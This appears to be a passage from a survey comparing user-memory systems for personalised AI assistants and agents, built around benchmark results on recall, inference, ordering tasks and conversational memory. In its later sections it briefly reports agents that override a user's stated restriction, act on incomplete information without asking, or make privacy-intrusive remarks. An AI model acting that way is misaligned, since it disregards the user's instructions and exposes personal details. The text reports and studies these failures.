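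It is also unclear how much of the infer score comes from the memory. Mem0's memory scored 21 points below raw entries on remembering, yet its reader inferred almost as well as the others. Generic outputs may explain part of this, since a model that knows which categories are popular could probably beat 0.25 without any record. The BehaviorMemBench results include no run with an empty profile to test this.

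More history did not help much either. Wang and colleagues grouped users by their number of batches, from 1–6 up to 22 or more. For all five systems with a model-written memory, the least active users had the highest remember scores when Qwen3-32B was builder and reader, and the infer scores did not rise steadily with activity. This resembles the flat or falling scores in LEAPS, but active shoppers have visited more categories, so the wrong answers in the remember test are probably harder to rule out.

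### Why a table of counts is hard to beat

Researchers had found something similar in shopping baskets before language models were used for this. In *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021) compared methods for predicting a customer's next grocery order on three public datasets. Repeat purchases were much easier to predict than new ones. In many settings, simply suggesting the items a customer had bought most often beat deep-learning methods. The papers that proposed three of the five deep-learning methods had compared them only with a list of overall bestsellers, a much weaker baseline. Most of the progress reported for recent methods came from suggesting more repeat purchases.

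Language models have not clearly changed this. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, had GPT-4o score how likely a customer was to buy each earlier purchase again. The model received 28 precomputed figures for each product, such as how often the customer had ordered it, so it did not have to count anything. The table shows ranking quality for the top ten places, where 1 is perfect.

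| | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Private grocery data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by how often the customer bought the item | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost, a conventional trained model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The smaller gaps are uncertain because each dataset has only 100 customers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But XGBoost came first on all three datasets using the same 28 figures, so the figures contained more information than GPT-4o extracted.

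Profiles written by a language model seem to be more useful for people who change their habits. In *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of profile for 10,000 users of a video streaming service. One was the average of the vectors for everything a user had watched, and the other was a summary written by a language model and then turned into a vector. The average worked better for people who rewatched things. The summary helped the 1,761 users who rewatched nothing in the test period.

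This matches the split between remembering and inferring, but a service can't use it directly. Sabouri and colleagues sorted users by what they did in the test period, whereas a service would have to guess in advance who is about to try something new. The summaries also made each user's recommendations slightly more varied, but narrowed the recommendations for all users together to fewer and more popular titles. This is a drift towards the average person, as in the simulated Kuaishou users.

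### A stronger reader gets more out of the raw entries

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger reader, Qwen3.7-Plus, and left the memories that Qwen3-32B had written unchanged.

| Memory | Remember | Infer | Infer: related | Infer: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entries | 0.694 | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.419 |
| Frequency table | 0.652 | 0.441 | 0.474 | 0.398 |
| LightMem | 0.646 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.430 |
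| BehaviorMem | 0.650 | 0.483 | 0.488 | 0.447 |

Raw entries gained the most from the change, 4.7 points on remembering and 5.8 on inferring. The frequency table gained 0.8 and 1.7 points. A better reader can find little more in a table of 30 categories, but a list of visits still has prices, titles and the order of events. BehaviorMem lost its lead on inferring and is now level with raw entries.

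Raw entries scored 4.3 points higher than BehaviorMem on related categories, which the user has visited a few times, probably because the list includes the details of those visits. BehaviorMem scored 2.8 points higher on new categories, for which the record contains no direct evidence. A claim such as "has a child" could point to domains that the user has never opened. This gap is small, but BehaviorMem was also ahead on new categories with the smaller reader (0.416 against 0.394) and with the other builder.

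These comparisons do not include the full history. At 50 tokens per visit, the median user's 736 visits would come to about 37,000 tokens, which current models can take in. A run on the complete record would show whether BehaviorMem's advantage on new categories comes from its inferences or just from covering more than the latest few batches. That run might not score higher than the recent entries. In StreamProfileBench, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 47.5% with a profile it updated step by step and 39.1% when it read all the posts at once. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same both ways (53.6% and 53.7%).

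### What the inferred claims add

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of BehaviorMem matter by removing them one at a time from what the reader received. Qwen3-32B was again both the builder and the reader.

| What the reader received | Remember | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.612 | 0.443 |
| Only the inferred claims, no counted facts | 0.529 | 0.438 |
| Only the counted facts, no inferred claims | 0.602 | 0.432 |
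| No claims on demographics and social relations | 0.608 | 0.435 |
| No claims on interests and current needs | 0.596 | 0.442 |

The counted facts contribute most to the remembering score. Removing all the inferred claims lowered the score by 1.0 point on remembering and 1.1 on inferring, so the whole chain from behaviour to characteristic, which takes several model calls per batch, adds about one point on each test. Removing only the interests and current needs hurt remembering more than removing every claim did, which suggests either that the difference is noise or that demographic claims on their own mislead the reader.

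For inferring, the claims or the counts alone work nearly as well as both together. The claims alone reached 0.438. Demographic and social claims helped more than interests, which fits the idea that a fact such as having a child carries over to other domains. On new categories, removing the claims about interests and needs raised the score from 0.416 to 0.423. But all these differences are about a point or less. No run left out both the claims and the counts, so the table doesn't show how much they contribute together.

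BehaviorMem's clearest advantage is its short readouts, which averaged 2,018 tokens, compared with 7,338 for raw entries and 7,084 for LightMem. A reader therefore has about 70% less text to process for each question, but this doesn't count the processing needed to write the memory. The saving would outweigh that extra processing for a company that asks many questions about each customer, but might not for one that asks few. Wang and colleagues give no length for the frequency table, but a list of 30 categories is probably much shorter than 2,000 tokens, and the table had a higher remember score than BehaviorMem with both readers.

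### A check on Amazon reviews

The team that developed BehaviorMem also designed BehaviorMemBench and adapted the competing systems to it. Some of its members work for Alibaba, which owns Taobao and makes the Qwen models. The team reports the results unfavourable to its system, but an independent test is still stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore also used *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark containing reviews that real people wrote on Amazon over many years.

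In MemoryCD, a model has to predict a user's star rating for a product, rank products by how much the user will like them, and write reviews and review titles in the user's style. Zhang and colleagues compared the full history with five memory systems and found that no method was best at everything. GPT-5 predicted book ratings best with the full history, where its average error was 0.330 stars, compared with 0.337 to 0.431 for the memory systems. Claude 4 Sonnet predicted them worst with the full history, where its error was 0.670, and improved to 0.371 with A-Mem. GPT-5 ranked books better with every memory system than with the full history.

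BehaviorMemBench also tests whether memories of one kind of product help a model predict a user's ratings of another. Without any memory, GPT-5's predicted ratings for home and kitchen products were off by 0.43 stars. With the user's reviews of electronics, the error fell to 0.30. Reviews of books alone made little difference. When reviews of books and personal care products were added to the electronics reviews, the error was 0.35. The extra entries seem to have distracted the model from the useful ones.

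Wang and colleagues again limited raw entries to the same token budget as the other memories. The table gives their results with Qwen3-32B as the builder and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the reader. "Other domains" means the memory covered beauty products, books and electronics, and the test covered home and kitchen products.

| Memory | Right item in top ten | Rating error (stars) | Right item in top ten, other domains | Rating error, other domains |
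|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entries | 0.567 | 0.485 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| Frequency table | 0.526 | 0.893 | 0.497 | 1.634 |
| A-Mem | 0.604 | 0.726 | 0.524 | 1.047 |
| LightMem | 0.576 | 0.586 | 0.508 | 0.678 |
| BehaviorMem | 0.616 | 0.650 | 0.563 | 0.756 |

BehaviorMem was best at ranking products, and raw entries were best at predicting ratings. Predicting a rating depends on how generous the user usually is with stars, and raw entries include the actual scores. The frequency table lists favourite categories without scores, which explains why its predictions were off by more than one and a half stars on other domains. A useful control would be a program that always predicts the user's average past rating.

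Which method ranks items best depends on the reader model. With Qwen3-32B as both builder and reader, A-Mem put the right item in the top ten slightly more often than BehaviorMem (0.712 against 0.700). In the same setup, the template profile, which no model wrote, tied with BehaviorMem on other domains at 0.661. Raw entries had the smallest average rating error with both readers.

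## Assistants using daily-life records in LUNAR and VitaBench 2.0

Most people who give an assistant their records want help with a question or an errand, rather than a prediction of their next purchase. Two benchmarks test this kind of help using records that mix travel, meals, hotels and shopping. LUNAR (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, August 2026) tests a model on giving advice, while VitaBench 2.0 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests an agent on placing orders and making bookings. Both compare searching the original entries with using a memory that a model has written, but they rank the two methods in opposite order.

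### Advice from twelve weeks of records

LUNAR contains 143,008 app records about clothing, food, housing and travel for 150 synthetic users. Each user has 12 weeks of records, about 950 in total or 11 a day. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, started from anonymised logs of a large commercial platform. For each user, a language model expanded a real person's demographic details into a profile. It then planned each week, day and time slot and wrote the records, using real ones from the same time slot as examples. The researchers then deleted the real records.

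The result was compared with other real users using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the times at which users did things, the divergence from real behaviour was 0.060, the same as between two groups of real users. The amounts they spent were less realistic, with a divergence of 0.105, compared with 0.037 between two real groups. Without the real examples, it was 0.330.

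Each user asks two questions, about flights, trains, buses, hotels, trips or paperwork such as renewing an ID card. Of the 300 questions, 188 need records from at least two of the four areas of life. In one question, a user asks at 06:42 what to keep in mind when boarding. The user's log contains a flight from Shanghai to Beijing at 08:35 that morning, a sunscreen spray bought in the terminal at 06:18, and a night in a family room with a children's theme. A model without the log gives tips that suit any passenger, but one that had it warned about the size limit for sprays, suggested clearing security by 07:15 and added advice on flying with children.

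GPT-5.1 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on two measures, with a generic answer beside it for comparison. Coverage is how well the answer deals with the needs and facts on a list that a language model drew up from the relevant records. Depth is how far the answer reasons from the record:

- 1: wrong, irrelevant or harmful
- 2: generic
- 3: mentions the user's data, but the advice would be the same for someone else
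- 4: draws an inference that changes the advice
- 5: combines several pieces of evidence to work out a need the user did not state

The generic boarding advice scored 2 on both measures, and the tailored answer scored 5. But none of those three records mentions a child, and people sometimes take a themed room because it is the only one left. The list for this question includes tips for children, so a model gets credit for guessing that there is a child, and a more careful model would lose some. Three people also scored 40 answers, and their rankings agreed with the judge's 76.6% of the time. This supports the judge's scoring of the answers but doesn't show whether the lists are right.

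### Four ways to supply the record

Each of the 19 models answered under four conditions: with the full history, with only the hand-picked records that bear on the question, with retrieval, and with extracted memory. Retrieval returned the 30 original records most similar to the question. For extracted memory, a single model, Ling-2.6-1T, wrote short facts from batches of ten records, and Mem0 stored them. Each answering model then received the 50 facts most similar to the question. The researchers also ran every model with no records. The table gives the average of coverage and depth.

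| | No records | Extracted memory | Retrieval | Full history | Hand-picked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.25 | 2.90 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 4.02 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.21 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 3.24 | 3.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.03 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.14 | 2.36 | 2.68 | 2.60 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.81 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 2.41 |
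| Average of all 19 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 3.05 | 3.44 |

Without records, every model scored close to 2, the mark for a generic answer. The best score with the full history was Gemini 3 Flash's 3.90, and the best with hand-picked records was Kimi-K2.6's 4.07. All 19 models scored higher with retrieval than with extracted memory, by 0.21 on average. This gap shows no clear trend with model strength, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it narrows as models get stronger. It was 0.19 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, 0.18 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.23 for Gemini 3 Flash.

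The hand-picked records serve as an upper reference because a model given them does not have to find the relevant ones itself. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 0.12 from them, so it was already good at finding the right entries among 950, while Qwen3-32B gained 0.70. The reference is not a strict maximum, though. The scoring lists come from the same records, so an answer that makes good use of another record gets little credit for it. As with Hayashi and Shin's marked passages, only someone who already knows the question could pick these records.

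Even when given the relevant records, the models differed a lot in how well they combined them. On questions that involve several areas of life, Kimi-K2.6 scored 4.14 with all the relevant records and 3.11 with those from only one area, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 2.32 and 1.93. Some of the drop with one area's records is automatic, because the scoring list still includes points from the removed areas.

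Using more of the record also made some answers intrusive. GPT-5.1 scored privacy separately, deducting points for remarks such as "You frequently travel alone". Models with higher personalisation scores tended to have lower privacy scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored below the midpoint of the privacy scale, and Kimi-K2.6 scored above it.

### Orders and bookings in VitaBench 2.0

VitaBench 2.0 comes partly from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. People wrote about 41 preferences for each of the benchmark's 56 invented users. Language models then wrote a history around each user's preferences, and people checked it. The average history covers four years and has about 2,100 events, including conversations with an assistant, searches and orders. About a fifth of the events are noise, such as orders placed for somebody else. Preferences change about 48 times per user, mostly by addition,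 but users also drop or replace some.

Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in time order, and the agent has 66 tools for finding shops, hotels and trains and for placing orders. GPT-4.1 plays the user without knowing the user's preferences, and answers questions about them with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide". GPT-4.1 also checks the agent's work against a list of criteria, and the agent fails the task if it misses any of them. The agents attempted every task four times, and Avg@4 is the mean score over those runs.

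Chen and colleagues compared three ways of giving an agent a user's history. In the first, the agent reads the full history. In the second, which they call agentic memory, a model rewrites one summary of the user's preferences whenever new records arrive, as in an earlier system named MemAgent. The agent always receives the whole summary, which can be up to 4,096 tokens long. In the third, retrieval, they cut the history into chunks of 512 tokens and return up to eight that resemble the request. Both memory methods therefore give the agent at most 4,096 tokens, so the length of the text is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The table shows Avg@4 for eight of the 27 model settings.

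| | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.503 | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking | 0.472 | 0.449 | 0.430 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 0.421 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.284 | 0.324 | 0.315 |
| o4-mini | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.261 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.231 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.067 | 0.084 | 0.094 |

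### Which models gain from a memory

Compared with the full history, retrieval lowered the score in 17 of the 27 settings, while the rewritten summary raised it in 14. Chen and colleagues' statement that most models did worse with a memory than with the full history is therefore true of retrieval but not of the summary. The effect depended mostly on how well the model did with the full history. Of the nine settings that scored above 0.40 with the full history, eight got worse with the summary and all nine got worse with retrieval. Of the 18 weaker settings, 13 improved with the summary and 10 with retrieval.

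LUNAR shows the same pattern. Retrieval helped only three of the Qwen3 models, those with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 0.77 points. This fits the idea of usable information, since a weak model gains from having less to read while a strong one loses details it would have used. The stronger reader in BehaviorMemBench likewise gained most from the raw entries. A short memory also narrows the gap between models. LUNAR scores ranged from 1.81 to 3.90 with the full history but only from 1.87 to 2.97 with extracted memory.

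GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most from memory in VitaBench 2.0, probably because of its small context window. The window holds about 16,000 tokens, which is less than a typical user's record, so the model's "full history" was presumably cut short. Even with memory, it failed more than three quarters of its runs.

### Why the two tests disagree about retrieval

In VitaBench 2.0, the rewritten summary beat retrieval in 23 of 27 settings, though only by 0.017 on average. In LUNAR, retrieval beat extracted memory every time. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because five were tested on both benchmarks. Of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 did better with the summary in VitaBench 2.0, Kimi-K2.6 did so only with thinking switched off, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with retrieval.

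Mem0 can lose information twice, first when it turns records into facts and again when a search picks 50 of them. The MemAgent-style summary has no search step, so the agent receives the whole summary. LUNAR did not test a rewritten summary and VitaBench 2.0 did not test Mem0, so it is an inference that this difference matters. LUNAR also used different embedding models to search the records and Mem0's facts, so part of the 0.21-point gap may come from the search model and not from the facts.

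The tasks also require different information. LUNAR questions often depend on a few specific records, such as a flight and a can of spray, whose details remain in the original entries. VitaBench 2.0 tasks often depend on a standing rule unrelated to the wording of the request.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a Cantonese sweet soup, at room temperature, delivered to her home. Her record implies that she loves durian and orders only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 for 26 yuan and the other rated 4.0 for 24 yuan. The search returned chunks that mentioned durian but none that gave the rating rule. The agent ordered from the 4.0 shop without checking its rating, met six of the seven criteria and scored 0. With the full history or the summary, which listed the rating as a firm limit, the agent chose the 5.0 shop. This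 user is an extreme case, as the summary beat retrieval by 0.18 over her 20 tasks.

Search results can also fill up with text that merely resembles the request. In an example from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, nine of the 20 results restated the request. A record about handing over work after a wrist diagnosis ranked fifteenth. The results contained several useful records but not the connection between them, which the assistant needed to give the work to the right people.

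The two benchmarks also use different kinds of records. LUNAR records consist of actions, and Mem0, which was designed for conversations, also did worst at remembering in BehaviorMemBench. VitaBench 2.0 histories include conversations in which users state things outright, as when one user tells the assistant to choose watermelon flavour for fruit tea from now on. A model writing a summary can copy such a statement directly.

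The scoring probably widens the gap. An answer in LUNAR that misses one detail loses a fraction of a point, while an order in VitaBench 2.0 that breaks one standing rule gets no credit. VitaBench 2.0 therefore rewards a compact list of rules more than LUNAR does, and precise details less.

Even within VitaBench 2.0, the ranking depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeded in all four runs, and by that measure retrieval beat the summary in 25 of the 27 settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.299 with retrieval and 0.259 with the summary. A likely reason is that a search returns the same text every time, while a model may word its summary differently in each run and drop a rule in one of them. Based on these results, a company that needs predictable behaviour could reasonably prefer retrieval.

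### Finding a preference and using it

An agent may fail because it never found the user's preference or because it found the preference and did not follow it. To distinguish these failures, Chen and colleagues gave agents the user's true preferences for each task. The DeepSeek models' average success rate was then 52.7%, up from 44.1% with the full history, and the Claude models' was 51.2%, up from 46.0%. Other families stayed below 50%, including Kimi at 43.8% and MiniMax at 42.6%. Having the true preferences thus raised the best models' success rates by five to nine points, but they still failed about half of the tasks.

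An agent can meet most of the criteria and still complete fewer than half of its tasks in full. If it independently meets each criterion 90% of the time and a task has seven, it gets all seven right in only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of cases. *AutoPersona* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported both measures on VitaBench 2.0 for a system whose main agent ran on GPT-5-mini. The system met 78.4% of the criteria but completed only 42.5% of the tasks in full. Before each step, a second, smaller model searches the memory and reminds the main agent of the relevant preferences. In tests of the system's parts, reminding the agent before every step instead of once raised the overall score by 2.2 points. Training the smaller model and letting it work in parallel with the main agent added another 10.1 points.

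Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the VitaBench 2.0 runs of two DeepSeek models, and it traced most of the failures to preferences that the agent had missed or neglected. Agents often picked a popular or highly rated item instead of the one that suited the user. The OmniBehavior predictions showed the same tendency towards an average person, but VitaBench 2.0 also encourages it. The prompt that generated the wrong options asked for well-known brands, high ratings and names like "Best-Seller", which would attract an agent without any record of the user. A generic choice that many real customers would accept therefore counts as a failure.

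Some tasks can't be solved from the record alone. For example, one user likes strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and asks for a coffee before a meeting without giving the time, so the agent has to ask when the meeting is. On tasks of this kind, the Claude models averaged 27.4% and the DeepSeek models 27.8%. The agents tended to act on incomplete information.

### Testing knowledge and action on the same preference

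Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested the same 1,000 preferences in two ways. The Know test is a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test is a request that doesn't mention the preference but should be affected by it, such as planning a spring picnic. The preferences belong to 50 invented people, each with about 30,000 tokens of conversation. GPT-5 judged the answers. An answer passes the Act test if it takes the preference into account in a way that the same model's answer without any memory does not.

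In the three versions of each preference, the user states it directly, mentions it in passing (in an email draft about sneezing and meeting in a tea house instead of the park), or only implies it (by asking for tablets for sneezing on windy days). The table shows the percentage of preferences that two models identified and acted on when given the full conversation.

| | GPT-4o knew | GPT-4o acted | Gemini 3.1 Flash knew | Gemini 3.1 Flash acted |
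|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 99.0 | 37.7 | 99.5 | 71.9 |
| Mentioned in passing | 37.2 | 22.7 | 56.1 | 37.6 |
| Implied by behaviour | 60.7 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 50.8 |

Both models could repeat almost every directly stated preference, but GPT-4o acted on little more than a third of them. Preferences mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, probably because they were never the topic of the conversation. Feng and colleagues also calculated a utilisation rate:

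utilisation = preferences known and acted on / preferences known

Averaged over the three versions, this was 32.1% for GPT-4o and 57.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, at about two thirds. The Act test may understate all of these figures. If a model's answer without memory already suited the user, for instance by suggesting an indoor picnic, the answer with memory could not show an improvement.

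Mem0 helped a weak model in this study, where the histories are conversations. GPT-4o-mini used 16.3% of what it knew when it read the whole conversation and 54.6% when Mem0 supplied extracted facts. Truncation can't explain this gain because the conversations fit easily into the model's context window. Mem0 also beat a search over the original conversation, which reached 31.8% with the larger of two OpenAI embedding models. LUNAR found the opposite for Mem0, including with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. This difference supports the idea that extracted facts work better for what people say than for what they do.

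To find the source of the remaining failures, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had information about a preference but did not act on it. They first gave the model the original passage containing the preference. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, which were therefore search failures. Next they stated the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", which fixed another 53.0%. In these cases the model had the passage but did not work out what it implied. The other 16.2% still failed.

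The cause varied with how the user had expressed the preference. For directly stated preferences, search failures made up 48.7% of the cases. A question about allergies resembles a stored fact about allergies, but a request to plan a picnic doesn't, so the system found the fact for the question and not for the request. Retrieval therefore explains part of the gap between knowing a preference and acting on it. For preferences mentioned in passing, search failures made up only 11.3% of cases, and in 69.6% the model had the passage but failed to recognise the preference in it.

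Feng and colleagues warn that models are worst at using health information. This was true of GPT-4o and of Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini, whose utilisation rate was 44.8% for health preferences and 58.4% for neutral ones. The strongest models used health preferences more often than neutral ones. Claude 4.6 Sonnet used 71.3% of the health preferences it knew and 57.1% of the neutral ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The main risk with these two models was that they didn't know the health information in the first place. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled only 21.6% of the health conditions that users mentioned in passing.

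Preferences about the assistant's own behaviour, such as whether it should ask before acting, seem especially hard to follow. In tests from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), supplying the right preferences raised the share of correctly chosen settings from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that scored at least 4 for following those preferences rose only from 24% to 59%.

Agents can also err by acting on a preference too readily. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes agents that had the complete history but applied an instruction to a new person despite the user's restriction on it. One of them even mentioned the restriction while doing so. In another case, the memory recorded an assistant's suggestion as the user's own preference, and four agents then followed it when buying an audiobook.

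In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a memory to prevent such errors. Each entry states a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. A user who has ordered oat milk for one delivery therefore doesn't get it every time. A small trained model writes the entries after seeing the current request and includes only those relevant to it. Lu and colleagues report that their system was more consistent on VitaBench 2.0 than the other memory systems or the full history. However, the model returns to the original log for each new request, so the log has to be kept, and the system saves less reading than a memory normally does.

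## What a single summary leaves out of a chat history

When an assistant answers wrongly from its memory, the system may have left the information out when it wrote the memory, or its search may have missed it when the question arrived. The final score is the same in both cases, but better search can fix only the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have a model compress a conversation once, and then they ask questions about it under several controlled conditions. Many take their questions from LongMemEval or LoCoMo.

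### LongMemEval and LoCoMo

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Some require the model to recall a detail from one session, and others require it to combine several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, or work something out from dates. Thirty have no answer in the history, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Each question comes with its own history of about 115,000 tokens in roughly 50 sessions. At most six sessions contain the evidence, and the rest are irrelevant to the question. Users often reveal facts in passing, such as mentioning that they bought a car last month while asking for help with car insurance.

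In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested commercial assistants on 97 of the questions, using short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it read the sessions directly. ChatGPT, which used the same model but relied on facts it had saved, answered 57.7% correctly and tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. Reading everything also lowered accuracy when the history was long. With 115,000-token histories, GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the sessions containing the evidence and 60.6% when given the whole history.

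*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which OmniBehavior used as a comparison for its video logs. LoCoMo's ten conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over up to 32 sessions. According to *AMA* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent memory system, 841 of the 1,540 questions in common use require a single fact, 282 combine several facts, 321 concern time, and 96 need general knowledge. In a blog post, *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), penfieldlabs counted 99 errors in the answer key for the 1,540 questions and reported that the model used as a judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

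### Separating loss at writing from loss at retrieval

Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, tested seven memory systems on all 500 LongMemEval questions. Each system had to compress a history of about 121,000 tokens, by their count, into 5,000, or roughly 100 tokens per session. Three models then answered the questions: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of them answered under four conditions, receiving only the passages that contain the evidence, everything in the memory, only what a search of the memory returned, or the most recent 32,000 tokens of the original conversation. Two subtractions locate the loss:

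loss at writing = score with the evidence − score with the whole memory

loss at retrieval = score with the whole memory − score with the search results

The table gives the averages for the three readers. With the evidence alone, they scored 0.53.

| System | What it stores | Whole memory | Search results | Loss at writing | Loss at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | The latest original text | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
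| Extractive summary | Original turns chosen by fixed rules | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| MemoryBank | Entries rated for importance, with older ones fading | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| MemWalker | A tree of summaries | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ReadAgent | A short gist of each session | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary summary | A model's summary of each session | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
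| Expected Predictive Compression | Evidence for questions the model expects | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Most systems lost more at writing than at retrieval. The exception was Expected Predictive Compression (EPC), which Yu and colleagues designed themselves. To check their measurements, they deleted a quarter or half of the entries from the ordinary summary's memory, which raised the loss at writing. Replacing the best search results with poor ones raised the loss at retrieval instead.

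The losses at retrieval were partly avoidable. The readers could take 5,000 tokens of memory, enough for the whole store, but the search usually returned only five entries. With a memory this small, a designer could skip the search and give the reader everything.

The absolute scores need more caution. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact text of the expected answer, so "the middle of March" fails where the key has "mid-March". This probably explains why the readers scored only 0.53 when given the evidence, while GPT-4o had scored 0.87 with a language model as judge. The rule also favours a memory that keeps the original wording, as EPC does. Two results are also hard to reconcile. Verbatim chunks, which keep the last 5,000 tokens of the conversation, scored 0.22, while the last 32,000 tokens, which include those 5,000, scored 0.18. LongMemEval scatters its evidence across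 the history, so the last 5,000 tokens, about 4% of the total, should answer very few questions.

Yu and colleagues also ran 348 LoCoMo questions with a memory of 2,000 tokens. EPC again scored highest, at 0.55 for the whole memory against 0.51 for the ordinary summary. Both scored higher than reading the full conversation (0.46), even though the conversation had not been cut.

### What guessing the questions preserves

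The ordinary summary's prompt asked for names, dates, numbers, preferences and negations, and the model still dropped many of them. Yu and colleagues give three examples, slightly reworded:

| The user said | What the ordinary summary kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm planning to move to Seattle around mid-March" | The user discussed relocation plans | The reader did not know when |
| "I definitely prefer Thai over Italian" | The user discussed food preferences | Wrong answer |
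| "I dropped the advanced Python course last week" | The user is taking programming courses | The reader answered that the user was still enrolled |

In each case, the summary kept the topic and lost the detail needed to answer a question. The omission in the Python example is the most harmful, because the reader had no sign that anything was missing.

EPC tries to keep such details by guessing what someone will ask. In theory, the builder looks for the memory m that minimises

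Σ_q w(q) · L(A(x, q), A(m, q))

within the token budget. Here x is the original session, q is a possible question, w(q) is how likely it is, A is the reader's answer from a given text, and L measures how much worse the answer from m is than the answer from x. The builder can't know the real questions, so a model writes five likely ones for each session and treats them as equally probable. It then picks out the passages that answer them. A passage scores one point for each question it supports, with a bonus for names, dates and numbers and a deduction for repeating what the memory already contains. The builder adds the best passages until the budget runs out.

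EPC kept 70% of the names, dates and numbers that appear in the correct answers, while the ordinary summary kept 55%. EPC also scored higher, and only part of that improvement came from using two model calls per session instead of one. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, a second call that only tightened the ordinary summary raised its score from 0.46 to 0.48, while EPC reached 0.51.

The ordinary summary nearly matched EPC when it was allowed to be longer. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the ordinary summary scored 0.33 and EPC scored 0.44. With 20,000 tokens, about a sixth of the original, they scored 0.52 and 0.53, almost as high as with the evidence itself. So for these questions, an ordinary summary works poorly mainly when it has to be very short.

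EPC's advantage also depended on how well it predicted the real question. It beat the summary by 0.10 when one of its own questions resembled the real one and by 0.04 otherwise. LongMemEval's questions may be easier to predict than the ones people actually ask about their own past, because Wu and colleagues had a language model draft the questions before people rewrote them.

### Why dates disappear

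Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, an independent researcher's study, looked at which kinds of question suffer most when a model reduces old conversation to its gist. It covers 1,501 LoCoMo questions about all ten conversations. Each of the four conditions had a budget of 4,000 tokens:

- Truncation keeps the most recent text and the first session.
- A rolling summary condenses everything that exceeds the budget, with instructions to keep key facts, events and decisions.
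- Tiered compression scores each session by its similarity to later turns, its recency and its density of names and numbers. It keeps high-scoring sessions word for word, reduces middling ones to three to five sentences and deletes the rest.
- Tiered compression with dates is the same, except for one added sentence telling the model to preserve all dates, times, durations and ages.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. The judge agreed with a person on 57 of 60 answers and was stricter on the other three, so it did not show the leniency that penfieldlabs reported.

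| Type of question | Truncation | Rolling summary | Tiered | Tiered with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 0.170 | 0.238 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Several facts | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Time | 0.137 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.470 |
| General knowledge | 0.323 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.427 |
| All | 0.171 | 0.238 | 0.379 | 0.468 |

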